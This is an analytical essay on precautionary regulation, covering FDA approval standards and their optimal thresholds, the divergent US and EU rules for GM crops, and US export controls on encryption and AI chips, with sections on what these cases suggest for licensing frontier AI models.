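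Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or to do nothing except cause side effects. A trial gives it a score, which averages 0 for a useless drug and *d* for one that works, with chance scattering results around each average in a bell curve. (A larger trial has a larger *d*.) The regulator approves any drug that scores above a bar, λ. A wrongful approval costs each patient *c*₁ and a wrongful refusal costs each patient *c*₂. Raising the bar slightly prevents some wrongful approvals and causes some wrongful refusals, and at the best bar these effects cancel out:

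*c*₁φ(λ) = *c*₂φ(λ − *d*)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. Solving for the bar gives

λ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*

If both errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the bar is halfway between the two averages. If the disease is worse than the side effects, the bar should be lower.

Montazerhodjat and Lo scored both harms on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They assigned 0.07 to the side effects of any treatment and 0.71 to pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment. With 1,027 patients in each half of the trial, *d* is about 2.8 and the best bar is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would clear the lower bar 28 per cent of the time.

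| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best rate of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Trials for the deadliest diseases are also smaller, because recruiting each extra patient delays an effective drug for everyone else.

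For pancreatic cancer, a trial of that size would wrongly reject 19 per cent of effective drugs at the 2.5 per cent standard. At 27.9 per cent, it would wrongly reject about 1 per cent, and the expected loss from wrongful approvals and rejections would be almost five times smaller.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market group FEE, cites the paper as evidence that the FDA is far too cautious. It argues that newspapers report the victims of a bad drug, while nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a good one. Regulators do face this pressure, but by the paper's own calculation the standard is too lenient for diabetes and breast cancer, which affect many more people.

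The 27.9 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Companies would probably submit weaker drugs if approval standards were lower. If only one in ten worked, the best rate for the same trial would be about 8 per cent. Lower standards would also make it harder for doctors to tell which approved drugs were effective, a harm the calculation leaves out. The ranking of diseases seems more dependable than the exact rates.

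### Unclear rules and the value of trust

Unclear requirements, as well as strict standards, appear to delay approval. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) finds that the first company to bring a new type of medical device to the FDA waits 34 per cent, or 7.2 months, longer for approval than the next. Such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. How novel the technology was made little difference. An earlier version of the paper found that approval times fell by about 40 per cent once the FDA had set out what an application should contain. A regulator could apparently save the first applicants months by publishing its requirements, without lowering its standards.

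Approval can also help sellers by enlarging their market, because patients and doctors can't easily judge a new device for themselves. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* estimates that the market for the devices it studied would shut down without the information from required tests. It finds American testing requirements close to the best level, and calculates that Europe could increase economic benefit by 20 per cent by requiring more tests before sale. Peltzman considered the same possibility in 1973, but found no sign that certification had led to more new drugs.

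Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that innovation increased, prices fell and safety improved after the FDA moved devices to a less demanding category. Rogers argues that companies became more careful because looser regulation exposed them to more lawsuits. The two studies are compatible if the FDA requires about the right amount of testing for the riskiest devices and had been overregulating some of the others.

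### Approval first, confirmation later

Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the benefit isn't confirmed.

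The agency approved 166 uses of cancer drugs in this way between 1992 and 2022. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that by August 2024 it had fully approved 61 per cent, 18 per cent had left the market and the rest still awaited a decision. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8, so patients spent longer taking the drugs that failed. Even full approval doesn't guarantee longer life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports evidence of longer survival for only 27 of 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020, while for another 33 the effect on survival was unknown.

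Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirming trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get the drug. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer approvals awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Europe has similar delays. More than half of the cancer drugs in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* still had only conditional approval when the study ended. Congress has since let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it approves a drug, which gives the company a stronger reason to start the trial early.

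### The FDA's changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA began offering selected companies decisions within one or two months. In February 2026 it published draft guidance on treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases, for whom a conventional trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the guidance.

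The broadest change came the same month. The FDA had traditionally wanted two successful trials. Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then head of the agency, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that it would normally accept one, together with supporting evidence such as laboratory studies of how the drug works. They wrote that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and that modern biology can often replace it.

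They also acknowledged that two trials reduce the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that 6 in 10,000 is too strict for every disease they studied and 250 in 10,000 is too lenient for the mildest. A single trial is therefore easier to defend for liver cancer than for diabetes. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a similar worry, that one trial may miss some risks of a drug for a common condition.

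The practical effect may be modest. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. Peter Pitts, another former official, objected that two people had changed the agency's standard in a short opinion article. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's longtime head of cancer medicine, said the policy was one reason he had left.

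Some of the other changes make the rules clearer, which Stern's findings support. In June the agency specified which manufacturing data it needs before a first human trial. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says some companies had been sending too much and could save 6 to 12 months. In September the agency launched a pilot programme to help drugmakers prepare first trials with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

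But the agency has also become less predictable. Makary resigned in 2026, and Prasad left too. On November 30 the government named another acting commissioner. Some analysts expect no permanent one before President Trump's term ends, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. A company starting a four-year trial can't be sure the next leaders will accept just one trial.

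### An FDA for AI

Several researchers and public figures have proposed that developers should need similar approval for frontier AI models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell assessed the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that a developer can get only after carrying out a minimum of experiments. They doubt that simply copying the FDA would work for frontier AI, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, those harms may spread beyond the user, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model.

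Choosing an endpoint is harder for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because people use the model for thousands of tasks, while a drug trial tests one treatment for one disease. Testers could score how well novices plan a dangerous task with the model, compared with novices who have only a search engine. That score would be a surrogate endpoint, since nobody can ethically measure the real harm. It also wouldn't measure the benefits, which the FDA weighs against the risks when it reviews a drug. Regulators could instead approve a model for particular uses, as the FDA does with drugs, but people would find other uses for it, just as doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses.

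The statistics are also less favourable for AI models than for drugs. By the rule of thumb for laboratory accidents, a model that passes 3,000 random tests without a dangerous answer could still fail about once in 1,000 requests, or 1,000 times a day if it answers a million daily. Attackers also search for a request that works, rather than choosing requests at random, and then share it with others, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't make the next patient's more likely.

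A rule that applied only at the point of sale would miss some risks. A developer could use an unapproved model internally for months to write software or help build its successor, and thieves could steal it. The FDA's control over drugs starts before the first human dose, and an AI regulator could likewise require permission before staff connect a new model to the company's systems. Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, but they can start on isolated computers and widen access in stages, much like the phases of a drug trial. The US government's reviews of new models in 2026 concentrated on the later stage of release.

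A pill stays chemically the same after approval, but AI developers keep changing their models, and customers connect them to new tools. The FDA has partly addressed this for medical software that uses AI. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask it to approve a plan for future changes along with the product, and changes within the plan need no new application. This works best when the manufacturer can specify the changes in advance, which is harder for a general-purpose model. Regulators also couldn't recall a published model the way they can recall a bad drug.

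Conditional approval may suit AI better than full approval, because regulators could limit who uses a model at first and learn from how it performs. The record with cancer drugs suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on developers to finish follow-up tests on time. European conditional approvals last only a year unless the regulator renews them. An AI permit could lapse in the same way, so a developer whose tests were late would lose sales.

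## Genetically modified crops: two rulebooks for one technology

When governments began to regulate genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1980s, they had to decide whether to judge the finished plant, as drug regulators usually judge the finished medicine, or the method used to produce it. The United States chose the plant, and the European Community, later the European Union, chose the method. Seed companies have offered both much the same crops since the mid-1990s, so comparing the two comes close to a natural experiment in precaution.

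Nearly all of these crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and produce a protein that kills certain pests. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

### Judging the plant or the method

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among three agencies under statutes they already enforced (Congressional Research Service, *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). The Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself, and the FDA handles food, through a voluntary consultation. The framework's central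 principle is that agencies should regulate a product for its characteristics and risks, regardless of how it was developed.

Older American laws fitted genetically modified plants poorly. USDA's powers cover plant pests, so its rules apply mainly when a developer has used material from a pest, according to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). Many laboratories use such material because one bacterium that is a plant pest is good at carrying genes into plants. American regulation therefore depended partly on how a plant was modified, not only on the plant itself. In 2011, for example, the company Scotts avoided USDA review of a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass by inserting the genes with a gene gun and using no DNA from pests.

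A European directive of 1990, which a stricter one replaced in 2001, explicitly regulated organisms according to how they were modified. Anyone who altered an organism's genes in a way that doesn't happen through natural breeding needed approval for each release, including field trials. The 2001 directive exempted an older technique in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants.

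### The moratorium

European approvals stopped in October 1998, although no law had suspended them. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" through a general moratorium, and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether Europe could require approval for them.

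By then the EU had its labelling rules, and in May 2004 it had approved its first GM product in more than five years, a sweetcorn for import. But European farms still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without disputing the EU's safety assessment, and more than half have done so.

### Fields, laboratories and approval times

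Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares in 2024, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. European farmers plant about 50,000 hectares, mostly in Spain, though Europe imports large amounts of GM animal feed.

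Research followed a similar course. American officials authorised four field releases in 1985 and 1,194 in 2002. In the EU, applications for field trials fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. The German company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move its plant science division to the United States. A commentary from IRPP, a Canadian think tank, attributes the move partly to the 13 years BASF spent getting a GM potato approved in Europe.

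On paper, American approval of genetically engineered crops became slower than European approval. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2016), in *Trends in Genetically Engineered Crops' Approval Times*, found that the American process took an average of 1,321 days until 1997 and 2,467 days from 1998 to 2015, compared with 1,763 days in the EU. The American figures include field trials, which makes the process look slower by comparison. Most EU approvals also allowed only imports, so a company could wait almost five years and still be unable to sell seed to European farmers.

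ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reported an industry survey that put the full cost of bringing a new trait to market at $136 million and the time at 13.1 years. In a 2022 survey, AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*, the cost had fallen to $115 million but the time had risen to 16.5 years. Those totals include discovery and breeding. For approval alone, *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) found estimates from $73,000 for one product in one country to $35 million for permission to grow a product in two countries and import it into five. The higher figure is about a quarter of the 2011 total.

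Delay adds a cost that these figures leave out. Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, compared the same gene-edited crop under the rules for ordinary seeds and under GM rules. In their simplest case, which relies on expert opinion, the ordinary route takes 5 years and $10.5 million, and the GM route takes 11 years and $20.5 million. Let *B* be the yearly benefit, in millions of dollars, if every grower used the trait. (The model assumes that half eventually do.) With future sums discounted at 4 per cent a year, their results imply that the project is worth

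6.83*B* − 9.37 under ordinary rules, and 4.85*B* − 16.52 under GM rules

The investment breaks even when *B* is about $1.4 million under ordinary rules and $3.4 million under GM rules. A trait worth $2 million a year would therefore be a good investment under ordinary rules but a bad one under GM rules, even if approval were certain. The USDA service that promotes American farm exports paid for the study, but it is hard to dispute that GM rules raise the break-even point.

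### What the crops did on farms

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM maize, soybeans and cotton. Its profit figures account for the higher price of GM seed.

| Average difference from non-GM crops | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
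| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage. Industry funding made no significant difference to the results. Studies in journals reported yield gains 12 points higher than other studies did, which could mean that journals prefer striking results or that they reject weak research.

The 37 per cent cut in pesticides mainly reflects insect-resistant crops, which accounted for 108 of the 121 measurements behind it. But herbicide-tolerant crops covered 65 per cent of the world's GM area in 2012, according to Phillips and Williams. Weighting the results for the two crop types by area would give a cut of about 13 per cent. Brookes (2026), a consultant, estimates a worldwide cut of 6.5 per cent in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*.

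In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that insect-resistant crops had reduced losses and insecticide use. But they found no sign in national statistics that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. Both can be true, because a trait that saves a badly infested field adds little where farmers already controlled the pest.

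On health, the academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it, and found no pattern suggesting harm from GM food. Such a comparison could miss a small or slow effect. But a European Commission review of 130 research projects had concluded in 2010 that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants.

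Europe's caution therefore seems to have prevented little or no harm to health from the crops that companies offered. Nobody could be sure of that in 1998, and waiting let Europe learn from American fields and diets, at no risk to itself, before deciding. The case for waiting weakened as the evidence came in, but European farmers waited another two decades.

### Golden Rice

The most bitter argument about the harm caused by delay concerns Golden Rice, which contains genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills large numbers of young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000. In 2014, Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its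 opposition.

Opponents reply that vitamin capsules and varied diets already work, and that the rice wasn't ready. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover pointed out in 2016 that the leading version had yielded less than local varieties in trials. An estimate that counts every year since 2002 as regulatory delay is therefore too high. But breeding problems cannot explain why the rice was later blocked in the Philippines, which had approved it for cultivation in 2021. An appeal court revoked the permit in 2024 on precautionary grounds, after a petition from Greenpeace and local farmers' groups.

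### Weeds, seed companies and choice

The clearest environmental damage came from the way farmers used herbicide-tolerant crops. Many sprayed glyphosate year after year, and weeds that could survive it multiplied. More than 50 species now have resistant populations somewhere in the world. Companies responded with crops that tolerate an older weedkiller, dicamba, which drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged an estimated 1.5 million hectares of American soybeans in 2017. USDA could do little about this because its rules require it to release a plant from control once it finds that the plant isn't a pest.

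Critics of GM crops also object to who sells them. Two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold about 70 per cent of American maize and soybean seed in 2018–20. Between 1990 and 2020 the average price of seed for the main GM crops rose by 463 per cent, while crop prices rose by 56 per cent. Patents and mergers explain much of the concentration in the seed market, but regulation probably contributed. Phillips and Williams report that developers treat their skill at getting approval as a trade secret, and that few if any products have failed on safety grounds anywhere. Companies don't apply in small markets. Suppose approval in one country costs $500,000 and takes five years, and the seed earns $10 a hectare. The company would need to sell seed for 10,000 hectares in each of the next five years to recover its fee. Universities and small breeders can seldom afford this, so a rule that many people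 supported because they distrusted large companies has helped protect those companies from competition.

Labels are easier to defend, because people may want to know whether their food contains GM ingredients for reasons other than safety. Since 2004 European rules have required labels on food containing more than 0.9 per cent of an approved GM ingredient. The United States did not require labels nationally until 2022.

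### Europe loosens its rule

Gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, exposed the weakness of a rule based on method. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption for older mutation breeding did not cover techniques developed mostly since the 2001 directive. A breeder could use radiation to cause hundreds of random mutations in a plant and sell the result as ordinary seed, but needed full GM approval to make one of the same changes deliberately. Inspectors also could not enforce the distinction when the resulting DNA was identical.

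The EU changed its approach on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Each change may insert or replace up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. A gene's protein-coding sequence may contain at most three changes. Breeders may also insert longer sequences from plants that can cross with the crop. A plant may have at most 20 changes per copy of its genome, which allows 40 in maize and 120 in bread wheat.

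Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies for category 1, nearly all the GM rules stop applying to it. Category 2 covers the other gene-edited plants, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and which member states may still ban. Plants with genes from species they can't cross with remain under the old law. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the edit. The law's stated reason for excluding herbicide-tolerant plants is that they can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", which is close to the American principle.

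AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) notes that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted such a change. Inf’OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, calls the change deregulation of the vast majority of new GM plants. Under the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), bags of category 1 seed must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the seed, but the food will carry no label. According to the European Commission, the law took effect on July 16, 2026, but the old rules remain in force until July 17, 2028.

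The United States has meanwhile had trouble loosening its rules. In 2020 USDA exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024 because the agency had dismissed its earlier concerns about weeds without sound analysis (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*). USDA had already exempted at least 99 plants. It returned to its older rules and in May 2026 asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered plants differently from other plants.

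### Why the experiment is flawed

Europe got the strict rule because many of its voters wanted it, so comparing Europe with the United States is not like running a randomized experiment. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The first shipments of GM soybeans arrived that autumn, and supermarkets soon began removing GM ingredients, although no law required it. Farmers' circumstances also differed. American farmers exported maize and soybeans on a huge scale and gained from cheaper production, while European farmers had subsidies, surpluses and, in many regions, fewer of the pests that GM crops were designed to resist.

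Two crops failed in the United States despite light regulation, which suggests how much public opinion mattered. Monsanto began selling an insect-resistant potato there in the mid-1990s and withdrew it in 2001, after large buyers of potatoes for chips refused it. In 2004 the company shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, largely because foreign customers said they would not buy it. European attitudes thus affected American farms, so comparing the two regions cannot cleanly isolate the effect of their rules. Even so, the rules and national bans must have kept some European farmers from seed they would have bought, since Spanish farmers took up insect-resistant maize where pests were bad.

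### Technique, capability or use

Legislators writing AI laws face the same choice of what to regulate. A training compute threshold is a rule about technique, like the EU's definition of a GM plant. But techniques change, and the EU took eight years after the 2018 judgment to correct its law on plants. NIH avoided such a delay with its laboratory guidelines because it could revise them without Congress. Enforcement may also become harder, since the amount of compute used to train a model cannot always be determined from the finished model.

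A rule about capability targets the danger more directly, as American crop policy was meant to do. Breeders usually pursue a particular trait and can declare it, but many of an AI model's abilities show up only in tests, so somebody has to decide which models to test. The EU's new plant law suggests a workable combination, in which the technique determines what officials check and a dangerous trait puts a product under stricter rules, even if the change that produced it was small.

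Rules about use would apply to the hospital or bank that uses the model, not to its developer. Existing agencies could enforce many of them, a possibility that *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) raises after comparing biotechnology with aviation and the internet. But some harms, like resistant weeds, may fall outside every agency's powers. Restrictions on use also fail when nobody can keep the uses apart. American regulators approved a GM maize called StarLink for animals but not for people, and in 2000 it turned up in taco shells, which led companies to recall some 300 food products. Rules about use could work well for AI in lending or medical diagnosis, where the harm depends on the setting. They are a poor defence against a model that can write attack code, because the model has that ability in every setting.

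## Export controls on encryption and AI chips

When officials can't separate a technology's good uses from its bad ones, they can try to control who gets it by restricting exports while leaving people free to use it at home. The United States restricted exports of most strong encryption until 2000 and has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Chips are much easier to control than ciphers, which anyone can copy, because every chip has to be manufactured.

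### Strong ciphers as munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were armies and diplomats, and the US government listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose job is to break foreign codes and protect American ones. By the 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption too.

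The government compromised by allowing exports of weak encryption. From 1992, companies could export software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so it has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and everyone else a version with 40-bit keys.

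| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export grade) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (the US government's standard from 1977) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

The 40-bit limit on keys in exported encryption software was meant to keep foreign messages readable for the NSA, but it also let researchers and students break them. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with Netscape's export version in eight days, mostly with about 120 ordinary workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

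### The Clipper chip and the courts

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover a chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves and listen in. Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could evade wiretaps by forging the block of identifying data that the chip sent police. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the block, so a user could find a forgery that passed by trying about 65,000 values, which took less than an hour. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

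Strong encryption was already spreading abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the Internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, scan and turn back into a program.

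Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The precedent is therefore weaker than people often assume, though a government that tried to license the publication of AI research should expect the same argument.

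In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for police to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let programmers post open-source code once they notified the government.

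By weakening the encryption in exported products, the controls probably gave the NSA years of easier eavesdropping, since most people use a product's default settings. The value of what the agency learned is secret. But people with the most to hide could choose strong encryption made elsewhere. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong.

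### Weak ciphers left behind

Many programs were sold in both the US and export markets, so they contained both weak export ciphers and strong ones. Developers often left the weak ciphers in after 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let attackers exploit the weak ciphers.

The attack targeted RSA, a method that lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key without prior contact. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the traffic. Export rules had limited that product to 512 bits, compared with 1,024 or 2,048 in ordinary use. An attacker positioned between the browser and the website could alter the browser's opening message to request the export version. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key the website sent back. Finding the primes then took about seven hours and $100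 of rented computing power.

More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates would supply the weak key, including the NSA's own. In May 2015 another team announced Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method, which affected about 8 per cent of the most popular secure sites. No major theft through either flaw is known, so the known harm is mainly the work of fixing them. But the controls were meant to leave Americans with strong encryption, and 15 years after the controls ended, Americans were at risk from them too.

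### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026 the NSA faced a new version of the old problem because AI models had begun to find weaknesses in the ciphers themselves. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress with officials since the summer. The administration reportedly asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request.

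On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the Internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but announced no pause in research. The weaknesses do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

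In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, argues against slowing the research. She supports delaying disclosure while people repair their systems, but points out that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, so stopping the attempts would leave them relying on ciphers nobody had properly tested.

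Secrecy about the details also causes problems. By December 4 the government had not named the affected ciphers, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts guessing from hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard that P-256, a method used across much of the web, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that clearly beats the best known one, which for P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, but at a billion billion steps a second it would take about 40,000 years. Soghoian worries that people who can't tell a theoretical break from a practical one will rush to replace their encryption and cause failures in the process.

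The case for keeping an attack secret is stronger than the case for the 1990s controls, because secrecy about an attack doesn't weaken anyone's encryption. The need for secrecy also ends once most systems have moved to the new standards. Pausing the research is harder to justify, because a pause delays the warning to defenders as well as the theft of American findings, and it doesn't stop a foreign laboratory from working on the same problem.

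### Why chips are easier to control

AI chips suit export controls unusually well. They are physical assets, which Vermeer considers far easier to govern than knowledge. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and has to be shipped physically. American rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, which include almost all advanced chips.

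In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. The rule covered chips that passed two thresholds. One measured how fast a chip exchanges data with others, and was set at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was a processing score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

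Nvidia's A100 chip performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the export-control threshold of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower connection to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later released the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

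In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added one for processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from avoiding the controls by selling many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 for processing power, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. Some French firms similarly stop growing at 49 employees to stay below a regulatory threshold.

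Developers still need far more of the weakened chips to train a large model. Using 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in 90 days, with chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about 33,000 H100s or 217,000 H20s. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, which makes it good at running a finished model. The score missed this because it measured only arithmetic.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

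In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights (the files of numbers that make up a finished model) of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, though it later applied an export-control order to Anthropic's models.

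Policy towards China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and related commitments. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original threshold.

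Charging exporters a share of their revenue does not reduce any threat that an H200 in China poses to American security. If the chip poses no threat, the fee is just a tax on American exports. The policy changes also made planning difficult for everyone, including Chinese buyers, who had good reason to look for suppliers that Washington could not cut off.

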